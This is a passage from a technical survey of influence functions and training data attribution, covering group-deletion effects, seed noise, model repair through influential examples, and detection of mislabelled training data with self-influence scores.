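The smooth margin gives the same ranking as the loss because each is a monotonic function of the other. The logit can rank training photos differently. Suppose a training photo raises the "bird" logit of a test photo by 1 and its "deer" logit by 2. The higher bird logit suggests that the photo supports the right answer, but the model is now more likely to say "deer". The hard margin, which is the right answer's logit minus the highest other logit, would fall, so it is a better choice than the logit for the bird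 mistaken for a deer.

The comparison also separates approximation error from mismatch. With all three choices fixed, the first-order estimate of a single step's effect became less accurate as the step grew, except for the logit, which changes linearly in this model. The inverse-Hessian estimate also became less accurate as the added weight grew.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and report the same qualitative patterns. The results for the behaviour measure and the training process do match, but the intervention results are quite different. Removal and extra weight gave almost unrelated rankings (τ of −0.052 and 0.060), and they agreed on the sign of an example's influence only 5% to 11% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. One possible cause is the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues described. If the network had not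 finished training, re-optimising it would lower the test loss whether an example was removed or given extra weight, so the two changes would seem to have the same effect instead of opposite ones.

The framework doesn't specify which choices to make when debugging a model, and it makes a failed method easy to excuse, since anyone can claim that the method measures something else. That defence is worth considering only if its proponents say what that other quantity is and show that the scores measure it, as Bae and colleagues did. The quantity also has to be one that someone debugging a model would want to know.

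### Can Hessian-based scores forecast short fine-tuning?

Schioppa and colleagues argued that influence can predict at most a limited number of further training steps. This is a difficulty for scores that use the inverse Hessian, because their ranking is nearly unrelated to the ranking for one step, as the last two rows of the table show.

Li and colleagues compared the five-step ranking only with the one-step ranking, and the two order about 2% of pairs differently. The five-step ranking therefore can't be much closer to the inverse-Hessian ranking than the one-step ranking is, and its τ with the inverse-Hessian ranking must lie between 0 and 0.09.

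The recursion from the earlier sections explains why. Suppose an example with gradient g gets extra weight at every step. In a direction with curvature σ, the shift after m steps with learning rate η, per unit of extra weight, is

−g × (1 − (1 − ησ)ᵐ)/σ

With a learning rate of 0.1, five steps multiply the gradient by 0.499 if the curvature is 0.01, and by 0.490 if it is 0.1. Curvature has little effect over so few steps, so the shift is almost exactly proportional to the gradient. An inverse Hessian with damping of 0.01, the value in this test, multiplies the same two gradients by 50 and 9.1, giving the flatter direction more than five times the weight of the steeper one. That weighting would be right only after much longer training. By SOURCE's rule, λ = 1/(ηK), damping of 0.01 at this learning rate corresponds to about 1,000 steps, so the test in effect compared a one-step forecast with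 a 1,000-step forecast.

An inverse-Hessian score can be wrong because it corresponds to too many further training steps or to too few. A developer who plans only a few corrective steps should use plain gradient products, which also take less computation. For a longer run, the inverse Hessian becomes useful, with damping that matches the planned number of steps, at least until the divergence that Schioppa and colleagues measured begins.

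The high early correlation that Schioppa and colleagues found for BERT still holds for that model. Their solver may have stopped before it resolved the flat directions, which would make their scores closer to gradient products than the formula suggests, but nobody has checked this. The logistic regression is also far simpler than BERT and sits exactly at its minimum, where the argument from curvature applies most directly.

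### One example against the noise of training

Even if retraining is the right reference, its outcome is noisy, because networks trained twice on the same data differ. Suppose the loss on a test photo has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, and deleting one training photo changes the average loss by 0.001. Measuring that change with a standard error of half its size takes about 80,000 training runs with the photo and another 80,000 without it. If deleting a group of photos changes the average loss by 0.1, the same relative precision takes only eight runs with the group and eight without it.

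Influence scores are also noisy. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changed. It proposes defining influence by comparing distributions of outcomes.

The fullest account of this kind comes from Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They treat each training run as one random draw from a distribution of possible models, which depends on the dataset. Removing an example changes the distribution, and its influence is the difference between the distributions with and without it. That difference can take several forms:

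- the change in the average of the behaviour measure
- the change in its variance
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other

Whether a score is tested against the average prediction or the variance across training runs affects which example looks important. In a small regression task with one input, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions across runs. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to pick examples whose removal should reduce the variance, and retraining without them did reduce it. Variance matters in debugging when a fault appears in only some training runs, for example two out of ten, because the data responsible may have little effect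 on the average model.

On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". This is a good answer to the ImageNet test by Basu and colleagues, but not to the finding by Hong and colleagues, who averaged over 50 seeds and still found that influence functions did worse in deeper networks.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that common attribution methods approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. But they note that removing one example barely changes the distribution, so a method that predicted no change would also come close. Their test on larger removals is more convincing. They trained a network to predict concrete strength, removed a fixed subset of the data, and used unrolled differentiation to predict the new distribution. The models actually retrained without that subset were closer to the predicted distribution than to the original one, in both average and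 Wasserstein distance.

A distribution is less useful for repairing a particular faulty model already in use than for choosing the data for the next one.

### When influence functions hold without convexity

The distributional view also gives influence functions a new derivation, which needs neither a convex loss nor a unique minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that the exact derivative from unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function as training goes on, under these main conditions:

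1. The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of all the steps has no limit.
2. The parameters stay bounded, and the run settles at a local minimum instead of a saddle point.
3. At that minimum, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions.
4. The curvatures there are either exactly zero or above some fixed positive value.
5. Near the minima, gradient descent with very small steps converges fast enough.

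The limit is the usual formula with H⁻¹ replaced by a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the curved directions and ignores the flat ones. A second component may remain along the flat directions, depending on the history of the run. Each trained model has its own minimum and therefore its own influence scores. If we shift each model by 1/n times its own influence, we get an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would have produced.

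This deals with two of the conditions that neural networks violate, a single minimum and a single model per dataset. It also justifies the common practice of averaging scores over several training runs, since the average estimates the change in the mean. On the concrete data, the correlation between the influence function and the exact derivative rose to about 90% late in training and was higher at lower learning rates. The component along the flat directions made almost no difference to the predictions.

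Another theorem in the same paper derives the formula by modelling the final parameters as a random draw that favours low loss. As the randomness shrinks, influence functions give the best small shift from the distribution before an example is removed to the one after. Among other assumptions, this requires the removed example to have the same loss at every global minimum.

These results explain why influence functions can work in small networks after long training, but they offer less support for using them in the large networks in the dispute. Schioppa and colleagues measured a curvature of about −5 in their ResNet, which suggests a saddle point, where Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect the derivative to diverge. Large networks also tend to have many curvatures that are tiny but not zero, which makes the fourth condition harder to meet. The theorems also cover only very small changes in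 an example's weight, while someone debugging a model deletes whole examples, often many at once.

### Two copies of the same mistake

The effect of a large deletion is easier to distinguish from noise, and many faults affect more than one record. A careless annotator may have mislabelled hundreds of photos, or the same bad file may appear several times. The usual way to score a group is to add up its members' scores, but this can fail badly even in a model with one parameter.

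Suppose a training set contains two identical photos of a bird, both mislabeled "deer" and both with a watermark that no other photo has. The parameter w measures how strongly the watermark pushes the model towards "deer", and the model classifies a watermarked bird as a deer whenever w is above 0.5. Each photo contributes a loss of ½(w − 1)², and weight decay adds 0.05w². The sum of these three terms is lowest at w = 2/2.1 = 0.952, so the model makes the mistake.

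Deleting one copy and retraining gives w = 1/1.1 = 0.909, and the mistake remains, but deleting both gives w = 0 and removes it. The second deletion changes w 21 times as much as the first.

At w = 0.952, the model fits each photo almost perfectly, so each has a gradient of just −0.048. Each photo contributes 1 to the curvature and weight decay contributes 0.1, for a total of 2.1. The influence formula divides the gradient by the curvature and predicts that deleting one copy will change w by −0.023, and that deleting both will change it by twice as much. But deleting both photos reduces the curvature to 0.1, while the formula still divides by 2.1.

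| Method | Change in w, one copy deleted | Change in w, both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.043 | −0.952 |
| Summed influence | −0.023 | −0.045 |
| Summed rescaled influence | −0.043 | −0.087 |
| Newton step for the group | −0.043 | −0.952 |

A Newton step replaces the old Hessian with the Hessian of the remaining data. For both copies, it divides the combined gradient, −0.095, by 0.1 and gets the right answer. The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic, but it is approximate for other losses. It also needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, whereas summed influence reuses one for every group.

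*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a compromise that computes a Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. In linear and logistic regression, this only means dividing each influence by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature in its own direction that the example contributes. Each photo here has a leverage of 1/2.1 = 0.476, so the correction nearly doubles its score. That makes the prediction for one copy exact, but the prediction for the pair is still less than a tenth of the true effect.

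Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) derived the general rule for linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. Deleting all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one, where h is the leverage of each copy. With two copies and a leverage of 0.476, the ratio is 22. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1, that is, as the copies come to supply nearly all the curvature in their direction.

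They call this amplification, and they call the opposite case cancellation. In cancellation, two examples can each shift a prediction the same way when deleted alone, but deleting both shifts it less than deleting just one of them. Someone debugging a model could then do worse by deleting the two top-scoring examples than by deleting only the first.

When someone adds data, summed scores err in the other direction and overstate the effect. The first copy of the watermarked photo raises w by 0.909 and the second by only 0.043, so summing scores computed before either was added would overstate their combined effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) note the same reversal in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, where influence tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group and overestimate the effect of adding one.

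### How often the sum goes wrong

Summed influence did much better on real data than the watermark example suggests. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing groups with similar features, similar gradients or high influence on the same test example. The predicted effects were often far too small, but their rank correlation with the actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

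They also tested two sets of naturally occurring groups. In a dataset about chemicals and the diseases they cause, simple rules had supplied the labels. When they grouped the examples by rule, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on test loss was 1. In a language dataset, they grouped the examples by the crowdworker who wrote them, and the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. Even these lower correlations are good enough to decide which annotator's work to inspect first.

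Influence may have done well on the constructed groups partly because they ranged widely in size, since a group a hundred times larger will usually have both a larger predicted effect and a larger real one. Koh and colleagues also built artificial data on which influence and the Newton step differed even in sign. They could not fully explain why the results on real datasets were so much better, and left open whether the same would be true for neural networks.

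Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that question in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. They built groups of similar examples, retrained without each group, and compared the results with the group's summed influence scores. They did this for six combinations of dataset and model, including small fully connected networks and a ResNet-9. The rank correlation was strong for logistic regression on handwritten digits but near zero in the harder cases. This fits the watermark example, since similar examples are most likely to hide each other's effects.

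Their remedy adds a term for the curvature of the behaviour measure B. If the predicted parameter change is Δ, they estimate the change in B as ∇B · Δ + ½Δ · H_B Δ, where H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of B. The extra term contains a product for every pair of examples in the group, so its value depends on whether the examples push the model in the same direction.

In the example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, influence predicted that removing the 10 would change θ by −1.5 and the loss at 2 by −3, but the true change in loss was −2. The new term adds ½ × 1.5² = 1.125, which brings the predicted change in loss to −1.875. This accounts for the curvature of the loss but doesn't correct the predicted change in θ.

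In all six cases, this gave the highest correlation of the methods that Heo and colleagues compared, up to 0.67 higher than summed influence. It would not fix the watermark example, because the behaviour measure there is w itself, which has no curvature, so the whole error lies in the predicted parameter change. A Newton step and an interaction term correct different errors, and the estimate for a group can contain both.

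### When a Newton step is worth its cost

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence with logistic regressions on image, text and audio data, deleting between 0.1% and 5% of the examples. Its predictions were close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect of the deletions. The difference was largest when the model had about as many parameters as examples, or more, and when weight decay was weak.

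In one test that resembles debugging, they added a wrongly labelled copy of a test image to a training set of truck and car images, then predicted how deleting the copy would change the model's output on that image. Rescaled influence was much more accurate than ordinary influence, which underestimated the effect. Ordinary influence also underestimates the effect of a bad record with high leverage when there is no duplicate.

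The guarantee for groups assumes that different examples pull the model in nearly unrelated directions. High-leverage duplicates violate that assumption, which is why the rescaled sum failed for the two watermarked photos.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow for logistic regression with d normally distributed features, when someone removes k of n examples and both k and d are far below √n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average error for random groups is

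- kd/n² for the Newton step
- (k^1.5 d^0.5 + k^0.5 d^1.5)/n² for the gap between the Newton step and influence

Dividing the gap by the Newton step's error gives √(k/d) + √(d/k). With 100 features (d) and one deleted example (k), the gap is about ten times the Newton error, so the Newton step is clearly better. But for the worst possible groups, this advantage disappears once k is well above d. This matters because a debugger picks groups for their expected effect, so they are unlikely to behave like random ones.

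Another option is the adaptive procedure that Hu and colleagues studied, which deletes the highest-ranked example, retrains, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats. It found more influential groups than a single ranking did in linear regression, logistic regression and a small network for digits, at every group size they tried. With the watermarked photos, deleting one copy would reveal the other's influence, since removing it now changes w by −0.909. But the procedure has to pick one of the copies first. If unrelated examples have larger individual effects, it will start with those, and Hu and colleagues show that it can miss the most influential group for this reason.

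### What random halves can and cannot expose

The linear datamodeling score avoids some of these problems because it compares models trained on quite different data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that it already measures influence on the average model, provided the recorded outputs are averaged over seeds. Hu and colleagues object that it assumes individual scores can be added up, so it may favour methods that fit that assumption over methods that describe the data better.

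In the watermark example, training models on random halves of the data partly reveals the effect of the duplicates. About a quarter of the halves contain neither photo, a quarter contain both, and the rest contain one. Adding a copy raises w by 0.909 when the other copy is absent and by 0.043 when the other is present. The additive score that best fits these models is the average of these two effects, 0.476, which is about 11 times the effect of deleting one copy from the full dataset. A method that does well on this test would therefore rank both photos much higher than an accurate leave-one-out estimate would.

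With ten copies, the test loses this advantage. A random half omits all ten only about one time in a thousand, and the model still makes the mistake if even one copy is left. A method that scores examples one at a time is unlikely to find such a fault, even if it accurately predicts the effect of training on random halves. The debugger has to find the duplicates first, for instance by clustering similar examples, and then treat each cluster as a unit.

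### Matching the reference to the repair

The right reference follows from what the debugger intends to do with the scores.

| Task | Reference | Behaviour to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the existing model with a few more steps | Two short training runs from the same parameters, with and without the change | Margin between the right and wrong answers |
| Delete data and retrain with the same seed and data order | One retrained model with identical randomness | The prediction that was wrong |
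| Delete data and retrain afresh | Several models with new seeds, without the whole suspected group | Average error, compared with deleting random groups of equal size |
| Explain a fault that appears only in some runs | Many models with and without the suspected data | Variance, or how often the fault occurs |
| Learn what the current model depends on | The proximal Bregman response function, or a pair of continued runs | Output on the example in question |
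| Find wrong labels | Labels that someone has checked or deliberately corrupted | Share of true errors near the top of the ranking |

A ranking meant to find wrong labels can be graded without retraining, although the behaviour measure still affects how many errors a method finds. The table also assumes that the rest of the data stays the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* deals with learners whose behaviour determines which data they collect next. For these learners, removing an early example can change everything that comes after it.

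If someone debugging a model plans to delete data and can retrain only 16 times, the earlier arithmetic suggests removing the whole suspected group in eight runs and a random group of the same size in the other eight. This comparison can detect an effect as large as the spread between seeds, whereas deleting a single example in each of the 16 runs would mostly measure variation between seeds.

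## Repairing a model through its influential examples

Repairing a model is a more practical test of influence scores than computing a rank correlation. Even quite inaccurate scores can pass, as long as changing the examples chosen with them improves the model more than changing other examples would have.

### Fifty examples and fifty steps

Schioppa and colleagues designed a repair to fit within the limited number of training steps that they think influence scores can predict. It starts from a test example that the model gets wrong and whose right answer the debugger knows:

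1. Score the whole training set by its influence on the wrong prediction.
2. Choose 50 examples. Proponents-correction takes the 50 strongest proponents of the wrong prediction and changes their labels to the right answer for the test example. Opponents-tuning takes the 50 strongest opponents and leaves their labels alone.
3. Continue training for at most 50 steps on the ordinary loss plus ε times the loss on the chosen examples, and see whether the prediction changes to the right answer.
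4. Compare the model's predictions on 50 held-out test examples before and after, to catch side effects.

They raised ε until the chosen examples made up slightly more than half of the training batch. As a baseline, they applied the same relabelling to random training examples that carried the wrongly predicted label.

For BERT, which classified sentences as positive or negative, both variants strongly outperformed the baseline and needed far fewer steps. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, proponents-correction raised the success rate by only 2% on average and cut the number of steps by 6%. Opponents-tuning was ineffective on this model because only 54% of the retrieved opponents had the test photo's correct label.

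A training photo that opposes "positive" in a two-class model must support "negative", but in a ten-class model a photo can oppose "deer" by supporting "horse", which doesn't help correct a misclassified bird. Measuring influence on the loss for "bird", or on its margin over "deer", would probably work better, because photos that lower that loss or raise that margin push the model towards "bird".

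Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the ResNet gained less because its influence scores were poorer. The learning rates may also explain the difference. The corrections used a rate of 0.001, which is 100 times BERT's original fine-tuning rate but a hundredth of the ResNet's initial training rate. Fifty correction steps therefore add up to as much learning rate as 5,000 of BERT's original steps, but only half of one of the ResNet's initial steps. The ResNet may have changed too little for the choice of examples to matter much. BERT's correction was hardly the small adjustment that the theory requires, since its fine-tuning up to that point had taken only 6,000 steps.

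The check for side effects is weak too. If a correction changed 1% of all the model's predictions, a check of 50 held-out examples would find no change about 60% of the time. The check also counts every change the same way, as Schioppa and colleagues acknowledge, even though the debugger may want the answer to change on a very similar sentence.

### Would a simpler fix do as well?

A debugger who knows the right answer can also fine-tune on the corrected test example itself. For a small step of a given length, no other direction lowers the loss on that example faster, because its own gradient gives the direction of steepest change. Influential training examples can only win on something else, such as fixing similar mistakes or leaving other predictions alone. Comparing them with random examples can't show whether they do. (Model editing, which changes the parameters directly, is a further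 rival.)

In *FastIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) had already made the missing comparison for a similar repair. They trained BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on HANS, whose sentence pairs mislead models that rely on shared words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" use the same words, but neither follows from the other.

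In each of ten rounds, Guo and colleagues took 10 validation examples from HANS, retrieved the 10 training examples that would most help the model get them right, and took one gradient step on those training examples. Accuracy on HANS rose by 5.8% on average, about 2.5% more than with steps on the validation examples themselves. The helpful training examples also worked better than random ones. Using influence therefore had a benefit beyond direct fine-tuning, at least on new test examples of the same kind.

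The method also worked when the helpful examples came from data the model had never seen. The gains were 5.9% on HANS and 2.7% on ANLI, another dataset for the same task, which were 2.8% and 1.7% more than the gains from direct fine-tuning. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, however, neither the helpful examples nor the validation examples had much effect. Guo and colleagues suspect that their validation examples did not represent the test set well. On the part of HANS about shared words, the repair lowered the loss without improving accuracy, so the loss alone can't show whether a repair has corrected the model's answers.

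The strongest proponents of a mistake may still just be the training examples most similar to the test example, which a nearest-neighbour search finds with much less computation. FastIF uses such a search to select candidate training examples before it computes their influence, which helps to cut the time per test example from over two hours to about a minute and a half.

The nearest neighbours and the most influential examples overlap only partly. A shortlist of the 5,000 nearest neighbours, out of more than 390,000 training examples, contained about 20% of the most influential ones, and a shortlist of 50,000 contained close to 60%. Random shortlists would contain about 1.5% and 15%. Relabelling the nearest neighbours would therefore change a largely different set of examples, and it would be a much harder baseline to beat than random relabelling.

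*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) suggests, as future work, replacing the extra training with a single Newton update to the parameters. The update would approximate the model trained without the bad examples, or with their labels corrected. It relies on the same inverse Hessian as the influence scores, so if the Hessian approximation is poor, the debugger may both pick the wrong examples and apply the wrong correction.

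### Deletion, penalties and rewriting

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried to stop language models from producing toxic text by deleting training examples. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored the training examples by their average influence on a set of toxic completions, deleted the highest-scoring ones, and retrained the model from scratch.

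Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the data reduced toxicity by 33%, but the model got 21% worse at predicting ordinary text and 13% worse at guessing a passage's last word.

Coalson and colleagues then subtracted each example's influence on harmless completions from its score, because common words such as "the" had been scoring highly. They also scored single tokens instead of whole documents, and selected at most 2% of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the highest-scoring ones. They kept these tokens in the training text but reversed the sign of their loss, so that training made the model less likely to produce them.

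The resulting models were up to 10 times less toxic than ordinary models, and up to 3 times less toxic than models trained with standard alignment methods. Scores from a smaller model, Pythia-160M, also worked for repairing larger models. Scoring a billion tokens takes 145 hours with Llama-3.2-1B on one processor, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some other speedups.

These are large effects, but the same classifier, Detoxify, selected the toxic completions that defined the target and evaluated the repaired models, so some of the improvement may be specific to what Detoxify flags. The gain over deletion also combines two changes, so it doesn't show how much the influence scores contributed. Applying the same penalty to equally many tokens chosen by a toxicity classifier would isolate the scores' contribution.

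*From Reweighting to Rewriting* more cleanly separates the effect of selecting examples from the effect of changing them. It studies abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four language models with one to seven billion parameters, the experimenters selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the instructions. Each time, they retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order. They also compared rewriting the selected examples with rewriting random ones in the same way.

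Deleting or upweighting the examples had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses as refusals consistently increased abstention, and rewriting them as direct answers reduced it. Both effects were substantially larger than when random examples were rewritten.

Influence functions had therefore identified good examples to intervene on, although removing those examples did not reliably change the behaviour. This is a reason not to treat a successful repair as proof that the repaired examples caused the fault.

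### Repairs with a known cause

When experimenters plant the fault themselves, they can check whether a method finds it. In *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020) did this with their system, Rain, for databases whose queries call a model. For example, a query might count the customers that a model predicts will leave. If the user complains that the count looks too low, Rain searches for training records whose deletion would resolve the complaint.

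A count of yes-or-no predictions has no useful gradient, so Rain's better method, called Holistic, adds up the model's probabilities instead. Suppose three customers have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 of leaving. The ordinary count is 1, and the sum of the probabilities is 1.5. If the user complains that the count should be 2, the behaviour measure is (1.5 − 2)² = 0.25, and the influence formula estimates how deleting each training record would change this measure. Rain deletes the ten records whose removal should reduce it most, retrains the model, and repeats.

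Wu and colleagues flipped training labels according to a rule and measured how early the flipped records appeared in the ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the fraction of labels that were flipped.

| Planted errors | Random ranking | Highest training loss | Self-influence | Holistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the matching publication records marked as different | about 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
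| Emails containing "http" marked as spam | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Emails containing "deal" marked as spam | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

Holistic found nearly all the errors in the publication data. On the emails, it did two to four times as well as chance, so a reviewer would still have to read many records without errors. Most of these tests used linear models, where influence functions work best.

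One complaint about a total can be more informative than many complaints about individual predictions. On handwritten digits, Rain found nearly all the flipped labels from one complaint about the number of 1s, but it needed more than 200 complaints about individual predictions to reach a score of 0.87. The target total didn't have to be exact, but it did have to specify a change in the right direction. When the target covered only part of the true correction, Rain's recall fell off after about 150 records, because the remaining data already satisfied the complaint. The query would have looked fixed to the user while flipped labels remained in the training set.

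In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) applied influence functions to robots that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The outcome of interest, task success, depends on how the world responds to the robot's actions, so they could not compute its gradient directly. Instead, they ran the trained robot 25 times per task and estimated how much each demonstration had raised the probability of the robot's actions. They added this influence to the demonstration's score for successful runs and subtracted it for failed ones. They then removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations and retrained, or used the scores to choose new demonstrations to add.

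The experimenters built a cause of failure into two of the tasks. In one, the robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and two-thirds of the demonstrations showed the bin being slid there. At test time, they made a hidden change to how the bin's mass was distributed, so sliding no longer worked and the robot failed every time. After curation, it picked the bin up more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of trials.

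In the other, the robot had to pull a book off a shelf, and the right movement depended on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull mostly appeared against a white background. When tested against white, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have and succeeded 44% of the time. Curation removed many of the horizontal pulls with a white background, and success rose to 84%. With 25 trials per result, each rate is uncertain by 15 to 20 points, but the improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

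The book task also included a rival method that trained a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones. That method attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed, instead of the background. The influence method did better because it connected the failures to the demonstrations that influenced the robot's actions.

Curation doesn't always help. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the robot perform worse, while in another about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. The scores rank the demonstrations but don't determine how many the developer should remove.

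### Was the cause found?

A successful repair is evidence that the model is fixed, but showing that the debugger found the cause requires different evidence. Suppose a model predicts the mean of its training values, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the 10 is a typing error. Deleting the 10 moves the mean from 4 to 2, but so does keeping it and changing the 1 to −7. Both repairs produce the same model, so no test of the repaired model can reveal which value was wrong.

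Proponents-correction can succeed in the same way. If a network mistakes a bird for a deer, the strongest proponents may be correctly labelled photos of deer. Relabelling 50 of them as birds might correct the prediction, but it would do so by training the network on 50 false labels.

The share of planted errors among the top-ranked examples can vary widely between datasets. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) examined one misclassified case from each of two datasets with deliberately flipped labels. For a handwritten digit, the ten training images ranked most harmful all had flipped labels. For a CheXpert medical scan, only three of the top ten did, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. Those scans may have contributed to the mistake, but they would have misled someone looking for flipped labels.

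An experiment that separates the two claims could go like this:

1. Train two models with the same seed, one on clean data and one on the same data with some labels flipped. Choose test examples that only the second model gets wrong.
2. Rank the second model's training data by influence on those mistakes, and count the flipped labels near the top.
3. Restore the true labels of the top-ranked examples and retrain with several seeds. This changes nothing for examples whose labels were already right, so it can only work by correcting flipped ones.
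4. Separately, force the desired label onto the top-ranked examples, onto their nearest neighbours and onto random examples, and retrain each time.
5. Add the flipped labels from the top of the ranking to the clean data, and see whether the mistakes come back.

If forcing labels fixes the model's mistakes but restoring the true labels does not, the influence scores identify useful places to intervene but not the cause. If restoring the true labels removes the mistakes and adding the flipped labels to clean data brings them back, the debugger has good evidence that the flipped labels caused them. When errors are duplicated, the third and fifth steps have to treat all the copies as a group.

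With real faults, there is no clean copy of the data, so the debugger has to rely on people checking the suspected records and on retraining without them. Guo and colleagues tried retraining for ten test examples, removing up to 100 training examples at a time. On average, removing harmful examples lowered the loss and removing helpful ones raised it, and both changes were generally larger than for random removals. This is some evidence of causation, though the effect of any single example was small.

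Some faults can't be traced to a few training examples. Guo and colleagues examined the training examples closest to the cases that BERT got wrong in the shared-words part of HANS. They found that about 95% of the influences were harmful, but the few helpful ones were on average 25 times as strong. Deleting a few harmful examples would do little to fix a fault spread across so many examples, but a few training steps on the helpful ones might correct it.

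## Finding mislabelled training data

To help find wrong labels, influence scores only have to rank them near the top of the list, where a reviewer will see them. They don't have to predict the effect of retraining accurately. In the earlier watermark example, influence underestimated the effect of deleting both mislabelled photos by a factor of 21. Those two photos still rank first, because no other training photo has a watermark and so no other photo has any influence on w.

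Influence functions may therefore still detect wrong labels well even when they predict the results of retraining poorly. But outside convex models, there is little evidence that they detect wrong labels better than much simpler scores do.

### With and without trusted labels

Self-influence needs no clean data. The debugger computes ∇L(z) · H⁻¹∇L(z) for every training example z, and a reviewer checks the highest-scoring ones.

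The alternative starts from a trusted set of examples with verified labels. The debugger estimates how each training example affects the model's behaviour on the trusted set, such as its average loss, and lists the most harmful examples first.

A trusted set takes human effort but needs less computation than self-influence. The debugger can average the gradients of the trusted examples and solve for a single inverse-Hessian-vector product. Self-influence needs a new product for every training example, which is very slow with an iterative solver but not with a stored inverse such as EK-FAC's.

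The two designs also miss different errors. In the watermark example, the model fits both mislabelled photos almost perfectly, so each has a loss and a self-influence of only about 0.001. Adding the second copy cuts the self-influence of the first by a factor of seven. Repeated mistakes therefore lower one another's self-influence, which makes them harder to find by that measure. A trusted set would reveal both copies, but only if it contained a photo of a watermarked bird.

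### Why a wrong label gives a large gradient

For cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the label's logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives the label. Suppose a network gives "deer" a probability of 0.05 on a bird photo mislabelled "deer", and gives "bird" a probability of 0.98 on a correctly labelled bird photo. The gradients at the two logits are −0.95 and −0.02. By the chain rule, the mislabelled photo will usually also have a larger gradient with respect to the network's parameters.

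Self-influence is the squared length of the gradient after the inverse Hessian has stretched some directions and shrunk others. Because the length is squared, the two photos differ by a factor of more than 2,000. If the photos are otherwise alike, the inverse Hessian would have to weight the correct photo's gradient over 2,000 times as heavily as the mislabelled photo's to reverse their order. A quite inaccurate Hessian can therefore still rank the mislabelled photo first, provided damping keeps the curvatures positive.

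The self-influence score is high because the finished model fits the label badly, which has little to do with retraining. The training loss, −log p, already measures this poor fit. In the four-number example, each value's self-influence is exactly twice its loss, so the two rankings are identical. Self-influence can improve on loss only when examples also differ in how unusual they are.

Both scores weaken once a network has memorised its wrong labels, since p is then close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero. Networks tend to learn consistent labels before they memorise exceptions, so scores from earlier checkpoints may still catch the errors. This is as much a reason to record the loss during training as it is to use TracIn.

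### The spam test

Logistic regression makes the difference between loss and self-influence explicit. If x is the list of an example's features, Koh and Liang's formula gives a self-influence of

(1 − p)² × (x · H⁻¹x)

The first factor depends only on the loss. The second is large when few other examples constrain the model in the direction of x, as with an email full of rare words. A model can fit a wrong label on such an email by adjusting the weights of those words. This lowers the loss, so ranking examples by loss can miss the error. The table gives four invented emails.

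| Email | p | x · H⁻¹x | Loss | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, common words | 0.10 | 1 | 2.30 | 0.81 |
| Right label, common words, ambiguous | 0.35 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Wrong label, rare words | 0.40 | 5 | 0.92 | 1.80 |
| Right label, rare words | 0.60 | 10 | 0.51 | 1.60 |

Ranking by loss puts the ambiguous but correctly labelled email ahead of a mislabelled one, and ranking by self-influence does the same with the correctly labelled email that contains rare words. Which ranking is better depends on which kind of email is more common in the data.

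Koh and Liang tested this on the Enron1 spam dataset. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated a reviewer who reads the emails in ranked order and corrects every flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, the reviewer repaired the data sooner when the emails were ranked by self-influence than when they were ranked by loss or at random. None of the rankings used the test data.

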